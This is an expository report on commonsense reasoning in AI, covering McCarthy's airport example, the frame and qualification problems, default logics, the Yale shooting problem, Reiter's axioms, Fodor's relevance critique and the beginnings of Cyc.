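# Real-world reasoning in artificial intelligence, and whether a superintelligence needs it

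## What does reasoning about the everyday world involve?

Real-world reasoning, which researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually call commonsense reasoning, means drawing the conclusions about everyday objects, places, events and people that almost any adult would draw. An adult can tell that a cup pushed off a table will fall, that a sofa will not fit through a cat flap, and that a guest who keeps looking at the clock probably wants to leave. Researchers have tried to give machines this ability since the 1950s. In the essay *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis write that the difficulty lies in spelling out for a machine what is obvious to people.

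### A trip to the airport

The field's oldest example comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In "Programs with Common Sense", which he wrote in 1958 and published in 1959, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. His car is at home too, so he should walk to it and drive to the airport, which hardly anyone would need to think about.

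McCarthy wanted a program, the Advice Taker, to use logical deduction from written facts to work out how a man could get from his desk to the airport. The facts are that the man is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the same county. One can walk around the home and drive around the county. Together with general rules about what walking and driving achieve, these facts should let the program deduce that the first action is to walk from the desk to the car.

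He deliberately left out the fact that one can drive from the home to the airport. *Discussion of the Paper*, the printed record of the debate that followed, gives his reason. Nobody memorises a separate sentence for every pair of places in a county, so he thought it would be cheating to give the machine one at the start. A hundred places make 4,950 pairs, and a person uses a general idea of what driving does to work out whether one can drive between any two of them.

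Even so, the plan rests on a good deal that McCarthy did not write down.

| Step | What has to be true already | What the step changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from the desk to the car | The man can walk; no locked door is in his way; the car is still where he parked it | The position of the man, and of the keys and phone in his pocket | The car, the desk and the house |
| Drive from home to the airport | He is in the driver's seat with the key; he knows how to drive; the car starts and has enough fuel; open roads lead to the airport | The position of the man, the car and the bag on the back seat | The house, the desk, the roads and the airport |

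The order of the steps also depends on these facts. Walking moves the man but not the car, so he has to walk to the car before he can drive it. Driving moves both, so the car will be at the airport, not in front of the house, when he flies back.

People don't run through the right-hand column when they plan a trip. But the column is a real obstacle for a machine that has only the facts its programmers wrote down, because an action leaves nearly everything unchanged. The frame problem is the difficulty of telling a machine what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything, and logicians worked on it for decades.

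In the debate, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, or the man might cancel his flight. McCarthy had also left out time, although the right plan depends on when the man has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast the car goes. Bar-Hillel's main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in its memory would have to pick out the few that are relevant to getting to the airport. He did not believe that any program could do this with all the facts in the universe, for whatever problem it met.

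McCarthy answered that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about the reasoning involved, not as a practical problem for the program to solve. He agreed that a useful system would have to be more complicated. But he thought the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that the rest would be easy once researchers had solved them.

Bar-Hillel's objection about relevance is more serious than his objection about the missing taxi. A programmer can deal with the missing taxi by adding a fact about taxis, but adding facts doesn't solve the problem of relevance. It probably makes the problem worse, because the machine has to check each new fact, which will almost always be irrelevant.

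### What everyday knowledge covers

The airport example is mostly about actions and places. Davis and Marcus (2015) took a broader view in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that machines would need basic knowledge of time, space, physical interactions and people to reach human-level performance in language, vision and robotics. Their survey is a convenient overview of the subject, though some of what they wrote about what machines can do is now out of date.

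Reasoning about the everyday world starts with categories. If a system stores the facts that Lassie is a dog, dogs are mammals and mammals are furry, it can infer that Lassie is a mammal and therefore furry, without storing either conclusion separately. Some properties hold usually but not always, such as birds being able to fly. A robin inherits this property from the category "bird", but a penguin does not, because the entry for penguins overrides it.

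Reasoning about time often requires only simple arithmetic. If Mozart was born before Beethoven and died at a younger age, then Mozart died first, because the year of death is the year of birth plus the age at death, and both numbers are smaller for Mozart. Davis and Marcus considered this kind of inference largely solved by 2015, as long as the facts were already in a structured form. Extracting those facts from an ordinary news story, which often leaves the reader to work out the order of events, was much harder.

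McCarthy's airport example is about action and change. According to Davis and Marcus, researchers understood this area well under strict conditions: one event happens at a time, every change comes from an event, outcomes are certain, there is a single actor, and the reasoner knows everything relevant about the starting situation. The man at his desk satisfies all of these conditions. Davis and Marcus give an example that doesn't, in which a cook is making pasta for a partner's parents. The same few minutes can be described as meeting the parents, cooking for four, chopping a zucchini, or lowering a knife through it. If the cook slices off a finger, the accident matters at every level, including the impression it makes on the parents. Davis and Marcus knew of no good general method for connecting these levels.

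Davis and Marcus's best-known example about physical objects is a pin and a carrot. If someone sticks the pin into the carrot and pulls it out, there is a hole in the carrot but not in the pin. People seem to know this from something more general about sharp things and softer things, since hardly anyone has learned it as a fact about pins and carrots, but it is difficult to say how general that knowledge is. Davis and Marcus ask whether the same rule should cover a nail in wood, a spade in the ground, a finger through a knitted mitten, and a pin in water, where the hole closes at once. Reasoning about shape is also difficult. A basketball rolls smoothly in any direction, while an American football rolls smoothly about its long axis but not end over end, and seeing this requires thinking about all three dimensions together.

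People can predict everyday physical events without doing textbook physics. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of a 1984 lecture, McCarthy asked his audience to imagine him spilling the glass of water on the podium. Everyone in the room knew that the glass would break within a fraction of a second and that the water would not splash ten feet. They did not know the shape of the glass exactly enough to use the equations for falling bodies and moving fluids, and could not have solved them in time to jump out of the way. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next, or what its own actions would cause. McCarthy's audience evidently had one that was rough, but quick and accurate enough for this kind of prediction.

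Other people's aims are harder still to write down. In *The Godfather*, the film producer Jack Woltz wakes up to find the severed head of his horse in his bed. Viewers understand within seconds that Tom Hagen, who works for a Mafia family, is threatening him, even though they have only just met both characters. Davis and Marcus spelled out what viewers grasp, which is that Hagen foresaw that Woltz would realise that Hagen had put the head there to make Woltz realise that Hagen could just as easily have him killed if he did not cooperate. This involves three states of mind, one inside another, as well as a purpose and a hypothetical murder. More ordinary cases have the same elements, such as McCarthy's example of a patient who will not take a foul-tasting medicine until someone convinces him that he needs it.

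Finally, people routinely draw conclusions that their information does not guarantee. Davis (1990), in *Automating Common Sense*, describes someone who finds the mailbox empty and infers that their spouse has come home. The guess is sensible, but perhaps there was no mail that day. Philosophers call reasoning from a fact to a plausible explanation abduction. Induction goes from particular cases to a general rule. For example, a newcomer who sees three or four white fire trucks might decide that all the fire trucks in town are white. Only deduction guarantees true conclusions from true premises, and Davis regarded much of commonsense reasoning as unavoidably non-deductive.

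A common form of this is default reasoning, in which a person concludes what normally holds and withdraws the conclusion when an exception appears. McCarthy gives an example in *Common Sense Reasoning*, another part of the 1984 lecture. You know that McCarthy has a car, so you decide to ask him for a ride. You drop the idea when you hear that the car is being repaired, then take it up again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. Each new fact changed your conclusion without contradicting what you knew before. This cannot happen in ordinary mathematical logic, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

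People also rely on defaults when they leave things unsaid. McCarthy imagined hiring someone to build a birdcage. If the builder leaves off the top, a judge will let the customer refuse to pay, because everybody knows that birds fly. If the builder puts a top on and the customer then objects that the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned that.

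Real situations usually involve several of these areas at once. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, works through a short passage about the disappearance of the Mona Lisa from the Louvre in 1911. The painting was in its place on Sunday evening and gone on Tuesday morning, but the passage never mentions a theft. To infer one, a reader has to know that paintings do not literally vanish or leave a wall by themselves (physics), that the painting must now be somewhere outside the museum (space), that it went between Sunday night and Tuesday morning (time), that museums own paintings (social institutions), and that the curators did not know where it was and wanted it back (other people's minds). Each of these facts is trivial, but the reader has to pick them out from everything else he or she knows and combine them while reading at normal speed. This is Bar-Hillel's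 problem of relevance again, which people solve without noticing.

### Knowledge, reasoning and expertise

Reasoning about the everyday world requires both commonsense knowledge, the unstated facts about that world, and the ability to reason with it. For example, when two objects collide, they often make a noise. McCarthy observed that a person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or a silence, or predict that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. Many programs of his time stored such a fact as a step in one procedure, so they could use it for only one purpose. A system may therefore contain the right fact and still fail to use it when it matters. Even a perfect logician would not expect the dog to bark without knowing that footsteps on gravel make a noise.

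Everyday competence is also different from expertise. Davis roughly defines commonsense knowledge as what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world, excluding what schools explicitly teach. He mostly leaves out specialised facts and conventions, so he counts knowing that people play cards for fun but not knowing that a king beats a jack. He admits that he has in mind a modern, urban, middle-class child from a rich country, and the list would be somewhat different for other times and places. The standard of "almost any adult" includes a little more, such as knowing that one has to reach the airport well before the plane leaves.

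MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, performed well without everyday knowledge. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that it scored better than practising physicians on its own subject and about as well as specialists. Its concepts included bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals or death. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then, because cholera causes rapid fluid loss that has to be treated first.

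MYCIN's designers could accept this because they expected a physician to read the advice. The physician would know about the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how to treat it, so the program could rely on its user's common sense. McCarthy thought that some other programs, including the chess programs of the day, needed no common sense, and he told a questioner in 1984 that the need for it was "not a truism". How much common sense a program needs depends on what it is for and how much its users can supply.

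The phrase "common sense" has other meanings, which causes some confusion. Bauer (2024) distinguishes eight in *AI with Common Sense*. For Aristotle, it was the capacity that joins the separate senses, so that a faint miaow, a moving shape and a feeling of fur are perceived as one cat. For the philosopher Giambattista Vico, it was the unreflecting moral sense that holds a community together. Politicians appeal to common sense when they want both sides of a quarrel to calm down. Bauer places most AI research in a tradition that goes back to the Scottish Enlightenment, in which common sense is a stock of self-evident knowledge that people share and reason from. This report uses the phrase in that last sense, to cover both the knowledge and the reasoning, and uses "real-world reasoning" and "commonsense reasoning" as two names for the same thing. Neither name implies prudence, since a driver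 who refuses to wear a seat belt may still understand what happens in a crash.

### The systems under discussion

McCarthy and his successors wrote facts and rules by hand, but most of the systems in today's debate learn from data. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text, using very large amounts of it, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the results, for instance by running programs or filling in forms on websites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to act, with direct effects on the surroundings, as the important difference between agents and earlier systems that only produced text or images.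 This difference matters a great deal for common sense, because a user may catch a chatbot's bad answer before it does any harm, while an agent may already have acted on the same mistake. For example, an agent that fails to account for the car being at the repair shop may have sent the driver's address to six people before the user notices.

To compare such systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks, and a comparison with "humans" means little without knowing who those people were. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also warn of an "evaluation gap", because results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They call the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because,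 on evidence from before December 2025, leading systems did very well on difficult benchmarks but still failed at some basic tasks. Fifty years ago, MYCIN's abilities were uneven in the same way, but to an extreme degree.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose measuring it with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this standard, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The two approaches could rate the same system quite differently on everyday matters, which adults know thoroughly but almost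 never study.

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that surpasses humans only at chess does not qualify, however large its margin. People disagree about how many exceptions the word "virtually" allows.

### Three senses of "necessary"

In a 1983 draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, McCarthy wrote that many impressive programs need little common sense, but that "general intelligence requires it". People make much the same claim about superintelligence, and they can mean at least three things by it.

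They may mean that superintelligence requires common sense by definition. On this view, an AI that proved great theorems and designed new drugs, but could not tell that a pin leaves a hole in a carrot, would not count as a superintelligence, because it would fall short of people in a domain that is surely of interest. This claim is about what the word "superintelligence" means, so no experiment on an AI system could refute it.

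People who say a superintelligence needs common sense may mean that nobody could build one without first building a machine that understands the everyday world. Whether this engineering claim is true depends largely on self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. If that research is mainly mathematics and programming, a system might make a lot of progress while knowing little about how kitchens or families work. If it also requires judging which results matter, or understanding what colleagues left out of their instructions, a lack of common sense could limit the system early on.

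The remaining possibility is that a superintelligence might exist without common sense but be unable to have large effects on the world, because it would keep misjudging objects and people. In the airport example, even a brilliant traveller's plan fails if the car is not where he thinks it is. But a system that lacks common sense can sometimes rely on people who have it, as MYCIN did.

These questions can have different answers. Even if common sense is part of what "superintelligence" means, a system might acquire it last, long after it had begun to design its own successors. By that definition, a system that never acquired common sense would not be a superintelligence, but it might still be powerful enough to do a great deal of harm.

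## Why was common sense so hard to write in logic?

McCarthy's plan for the Advice Taker, the program that was to deduce how to get to the airport, grew into decades of research. His *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) describes this research as work on programs that represent what they know as sentences of mathematical logic and choose their actions by inference from those sentences. Logic appealed to researchers because it is exact. A researcher can write down some everyday facts, work out what follows from them, and compare the result with what people conclude. When the two disagree, something is missing from the facts, often something nobody had thought worth saying.

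### Situations and actions

The standard notation, called the situation calculus, comes from *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a program has only some facts about it. A fluent is a property that can differ from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that results when person p does action a in situation s.

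McCarthy and Hayes use this notation to say how a key opens a safe:

```
has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) ∧ at(p, safe, s)
    → open(safe, result(p, open-with(safe, key), s))
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". If a person is at the safe and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key.

In McCarthy and Hayes's next example, a man wants to talk to a friend. He has a telephone and a telephone book, the book lists the friend's number, and the friend is at home. The plan is to look up the number and dial it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down what each step achieves, but could not prove that the plan would work. Dialling requires a telephone, and although the man had one at the start, their premises did not establish that he still had it after looking up the number, or that the friend was still at home. They repaired the proof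 by adding a premise that looking up a number changes neither of these things, but they admitted that the addition was "quite ad hoc".

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that with n actions and m fluents, or properties that can change, a programmer might have to write m × n such statements. For 50 actions and 200 properties, that is up to 10,000. Even if each action changes three properties, the programmer might still have to write 9,850 statements about what stays the same. Each new action can add up to 200 more.

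A programmer can't rely on blanket rules to state what actions leave unchanged. In *Cognitive Wheels*, a 1984 essay on the frame problem, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers the rule that anything blue stays blue. The rule is false because people can paint blue things another color. Almost any property can change under some action, so the programmer has to consider every pairing of an action with a property.

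### Exceptions and side effects

Statements about what an action does achieve are also unreliable. McCarthy and Hayes listed ways the telephone plan could fail. Someone might have torn out the page or inked over the number, the company might have misprinted it, the telephone system might be out of order, or the friend might have fallen ill. A programmer can add a condition to rule out each of these, but there is always another way the plan could fail. This difficulty of stating when an action will succeed is called the qualification problem.

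The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon comes out too, although the rule for moving cups does not mention spoons.

This makes the frame problem harder to solve. Dennett describes a shortcut from 1971, in which a planning system assumed that an action changes only what its definition lists. That saves writing thousands of statements, but the system then wrongly infers that the spoon is still in the cupboard. The programmer wants it to assume that most things stay put, but not things that are inside, on top of or attached to whatever is moving.

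### Conclusions that a program can take back

The programmer would like to write a single rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Suppose a program contains the statement that moving an object never changes its colour, and someone then adds the fact that a chair turned green when it was moved into a vat of paint. The program keeps the general statement and now contains a contradiction, from which classical logic allows it to prove anything.

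McCarthy and Hayes already saw in 1969 that they would need something else, and they sketched a logic with operators for "normally" and "probably". They warned that these ideas were tentative and might prove useless. They did not think attaching a numerical probability to every sentence would work instead, because people rarely have the information needed to calculate the probabilities.

McCarthy later used a puzzle, which Dennett quotes at length, to explain the kind of reasoning that was needed. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster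 might swallow it. Nothing in the puzzle rules out any of this. An ordinary solver assumes that nothing is relevant beyond what the puzzle mentions, but would drop that assumption at once if told there were no oars.

By 1980 researchers had produced several logics for default reasoning of this kind. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules with the following form:

```
bird(x) : M flies(x)
--------------------
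      flies(x)
```

The M means "it is consistent to suppose that". If x is a bird and the program cannot prove that x doesn't fly, it may conclude that x flies. If it later learns that x is a penguin, it drops the conclusion.

Rules like this can conflict. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. By default, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Whichever rule the program applies first blocks the other, so there are two consistent sets of beliefs, and Nixon is a pacifist in only one of them. Hanks and McDermott let a program infer only what is true in all such sets, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, which seems right.

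McCarthy's own method, circumscription, works by keeping exceptions to a minimum. The programmer marks exceptions with a predicate, Ab, for "abnormal". A model is a way the world could be that makes all the axioms true. Circumscription discards a model if another one has only some of its exceptions and no new ones, and it accepts as conclusions whatever holds in all the models that remain. McCarthy proposed to replace the thousands of statements about non-change with one:

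```
holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))
```

Under one axiom, a fact that holds in a situation still holds after an event, unless something is abnormal about that fact and event in that situation. Circumscription then makes abnormality as rare as the other axioms allow. This looked like a solution to the frame problem.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tried the method on a very small story. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots him. They published the result in 1986 and revised it as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), the version that most later writers cite. The story needs four axioms, which apply to every fact f, event e and situation s:

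```
1. holds(alive, S0)
2. holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))
```

The man is alive in the starting situation, S0. Loading makes the gun loaded. Shooting with a loaded gun kills him, which is an exception to the fourth axiom, the rule that facts persist. S1 is the situation after loading, S2 after waiting and S3 after shooting. No axiom covers waiting, because waiting is supposed to change nothing.

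Anyone who hears the story concludes that the man dies. The axioms, with as few exceptions as possible, allow two outcomes.

| | Intended outcome | Unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Alive | Alive |
| S1, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one exception to "nothing changes" | Being alive does not survive the shot | Being loaded does not survive the wait |

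The intended outcome comes from starting at the beginning and assuming at each step that nothing unusual happens. The man is still alive after the gun is loaded, and after the wait he is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 then forces an exception, because someone shoots him with a loaded gun.

The unwanted outcome comes from reasoning backward. If nothing abnormal happens when the gun is fired, the man stays alive. By axiom 3, the gun then cannot have been loaded in S2, since that would have made the shot abnormal. But by axiom 2 it was loaded in S1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. By axiom 4, this can happen only if the wait was abnormal.

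Minimising exceptions does not rule out this second story, even though its extra event is unexplained, because both stories contain exactly one exception. At least one is unavoidable, since if the gun is loaded in S2, the shot is an exception because it kills the man, and if it is not loaded, the wait is an exception because the gun became unloaded during it. Circumscription discards a model only if an exception can be removed without adding another. Here, removing either the death or the unloading brings back the other. Circumscription therefore keeps both models, and we can conclude only that the man is alive or dead in S3.

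People reject the unwanted outcome because nothing in the story would unload the gun, whereas the shooting is an obvious cause of death. The axioms don't represent causes, so a death by shooting and an unloading without a cause count equally as exceptions.

Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in the logic that McDermott had invented with Jon Doyle. Changing the notation for time made no difference. The result surprised them because, unlike the Nixon example, the story has only one default rule. The rule conflicts with itself because applying it to the wait prevents the program from applying it to the shot.

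Researchers proposed two repairs almost at once. Yoav Shoham suggested preferring the outcome in which exceptions happen as late as possible. The unloading in the unintended story happens earlier than the death in the intended one, so only the intended story remains. Vladimir Lifschitz revised circumscription so that a programmer could state such a preference inside the logic.

Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied with either. Researchers had hoped that one simple addition to logic would give the right defaults on any subject. Instead, they had to know which conclusion was right, find an ordering that produced it, and write that ordering into the axioms. Hanks and McDermott wrote, "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion." They also pointed out that the ordering would not suit every story. If several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think that the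 gun was no longer loaded. The theft of the Mona Lisa is another awkward case, since a rule that puts changes as late as possible would date it to just before someone noticed the empty wall.

### Reiter's successor state axioms

Reiter published a different repair in 1991, in a paper whose title promises "a simple solution (sometimes)". Instead of describing each action and everything it leaves alone, the programmer takes each property in turn and lists everything that can make it true or false. For the shooting story, two of these successor state axioms are enough:

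```
loaded after a  ↔  a is load, or loaded before a
alive after a   ↔  alive before a, and not (a is shoot and loaded before a)
```

The double arrow means "if and only if". After the loading, the gun is loaded. It was loaded before the wait, so it is still loaded afterwards, and the shot kills the man. The first axiom rules out the story in which the gun unloads itself. (If firing should empty the gun, the programmer adds that to the first axiom.) This is all ordinary logic, and the program never has to take back a conclusion.

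The double arrow means that the causes on the list are the only ones. The programmer still assumes that nothing else happens, but makes that assumption once, when writing the list. The domain with 50 actions and 200 properties needs 200 such axioms, each mentioning only the actions that affect its property, in place of up to 10,000 statements. It also needs axioms that specify when each action is possible.

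Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that Reiter's axioms solve only the representational side of the problem, which is how much someone has to write down, and not the inferential side, which is how much work the program does. To find the complete state after ten actions, a program that uses these axioms may have to carry each of the 200 properties through every step. That takes 2,000 inferences, nearly all of which establish that a property hasn't changed. Thielscher instead proposes axioms that update the state as a whole, so that the unchanged part carries over without separate proofs.

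Reiter's solution works only "sometimes", as the title of his paper states. If the story later includes a thief who removes the bullets, the programmer has to rewrite the axiom for "loaded", since adding the thief alone would produce a contradiction. Likewise, the spoon is in the right place only if its axiom mentions the cup. The basic situation calculus also simplifies the world. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that it cannot represent how long an action takes, describe two actions at once, allow for events the program does not know about, or represent a continuous movement such as pushing a box across a room.

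Researchers have since extended the formalisms to cover many such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", which seems fair if someone can list the relevant actions, properties and causes in advance. People may understand a warehouse or a chemical plant well enough to do that, but probably not an ordinary kitchen, where the list would have to include anything a child might do.

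### How does anyone know what is relevant?

Philosophers used the name "frame problem" for a broader problem. Dennett introduces it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 had that information, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

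The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb explodes too.

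R1's failure is an example of the ramification problem, and better axioms about wagons would fix it. The other two robots ran out of time because they had to examine a fact before they could tell that it did not matter, and better axioms would not have helped them. Adding axioms about relevance makes this worse, as the AI researcher Marvin Minsky observed in a passage that Dennett quotes, because the system still proves all the unwanted theorems and then proves more theorems about their irrelevance.

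Dennett argues that more accurate knowledge would not help either. Suppose R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the probability about the bomb among all the others before the bomb went off. In his account, an intelligent agent needs to ignore most of what it knows without first looking through it.

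The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the difficulty might make it impossible to explain thinking as computation. He called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". His main argument was that anything a person knows could turn out to bear on a decision, so nobody can determine in advance which facts are relevant. Relevance also depends on the task. A robot that takes a cup from the cupboard to make tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, whereas a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to know that part of the shelf is now bare. A programmer could write rules for which facts matter in each context, but to recognise the context, the robot would already have to know which features of the scene were relevant. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, saw this as an infinite regress.

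Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Turning the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The example is silly, but it shows that "most properties don't change" is true only if someone first makes a sensible selection of properties.

Many AI researchers felt that philosophers had taken their term and attached it to a different question. Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas." In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) also finds only a superficial relation between the original problem and the objections to computational theories of mind that later took its name. This seems right about the history, since Reiter's axioms do not determine what a robot should think about, and nobody designed them to. But the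 broader problem is still real, and Bar-Hillel had raised a version of it in 1958, before the frame problem had a name.

The most direct reply to Fodor is that he set the standard too high. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) give the example of choosing a main course for Granny. She likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, a veal dish, so you choose that. She also once complained that good veal had become impossible to find, but this doesn't come to mind. Nobody considers all the relevant evidence, they argue, and it would be foolish to try, because thinking takes effort. People start with whatever is easiest to notice or remember, and turn to something else when the effort stops producing results. This answers Hamlet's question about when to stop thinking, though people will sometimes stop too soon.

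It works only if the things that come to mind easily tend to be the ones that matter. Sperber and Wilson think that evolution and learning have organised human memory in this way, but they say they have no theory of memory of their own. An engineer trying to build such a system in 1996 would have learned that a good memory solves much of the problem, but not how to make one. The difficulty may not be confined to machines that store sentences. Some philosophers argue that neural networks have it too, and language models do sometimes fail to use a relevant fact that they can state when asked.

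### McDermott changes his mind

McDermott had helped to invent one of the default logics, so his turn against the whole enterprise attracted attention. His paper "A Critique of Pure Reason" was circulating by 1986, and the journal *Computational Intelligence* published it in 1987 with a set of replies. Researchers in the logical programme assumed that they could write down what people know first and decide later how a program should use it. That makes sense if a large part of thinking is deduction, since what follows from a set of sentences does not depend on who is using them or why. McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who works out how a soda cup came to be empty, for instance, is using abduction. Default logic was supposed to cover some of the reasoning that deduction leaves out, but the shooting problem had shown how badly it could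 fail. McDermott concluded that researchers might as well start writing programs straight away.

Some colleagues thought he had been too gentle. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a mistake in the argument. They believed the problems with logic went deeper than he had said.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with most of the criticism but not with the conclusion. He regarded each inference as an action by an agent, which may or may not be worth the effort. Logic determines which conclusions are permissible, but nearly all of them are useless, and choosing among them requires goals and preferences as well as beliefs. Two agents with identical beliefs could therefore be "intelligent or stupid", depending on their motivations. Doyle saw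 this as a reason to write down preferences and plans too. He still wanted researchers to specify what a program should do before building it, because the intention is very hard to recover from the finished code.

*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a draft reply among McCarthy's papers, defends deduction more directly. Someone who has never studied geometry can tell by looking that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Mathematicians eventually made geometry a deductive subject, so the same inference is also a deduction, and computers benefit from that. According to the draft, the useful question is which inferences a machine could make by deduction, however people make them. Everyday physics might also become a deductive subject after many years of work. This is a good answer to the claim that people rarely deduce things, but it assumes that everyday physics is as orderly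 as geometry, which was the point in dispute.

In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy wrote that his group had already taken a few months to produce two formalisms that dealt with the shooting problem. McDermott might get lucky and find a puzzle that would take years, but "We logicists will keep at it". McCarthy was right about the shooting problem, but he conceded a good deal on the larger question. He accepted that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, that serious problems remained unsolved even in toy worlds, and that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it, because no formalism was general enough. But he thought that only a much better method that was not logic in disguise could beat the logicists, and he bet that anyone who tried to express everyday knowledge in a form that others could use would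 end up reintroducing most of logic. Other researchers thought that machines lacked facts more than anything else, and the Cyc project had already begun to write them down by hand.

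## Why did collecting everyday facts fall short?

Even with a perfect logic of actions and defaults, a program needs facts to reason about. In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat set out to supply them. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that machine learning and language understanding had failed to scale up because the programs lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. They took the project's name from "encyclopedia" and planned to spend ten years encoding 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them.

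Lenat thought that people had to write everyday facts by hand because a program could learn them by reading only if it already knew some. In "The box is in the pen", for example, a reader has to know how big boxes and pens are to tell that the pen is an enclosure. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains that his team meant to "prime the pump" with about a million handwritten axioms and then, starting in the mid-1990s, have the program learn more, largely from text.

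### How Cyc works

Cyc's entries are things that nobody bothers to say. For example, Lenat notes that nobody eats while asleep, and that a person's nose is usually visible but their heart is not. Another example is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Cyc's staff found many everyday facts by asking what writers take for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers know that the head is the horse's, and that "its roof" would mean the barn's. The staff member writes down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalises each statement as far as possible while keeping it usually true. The results include that animals have heads and that anything with a head has only one.

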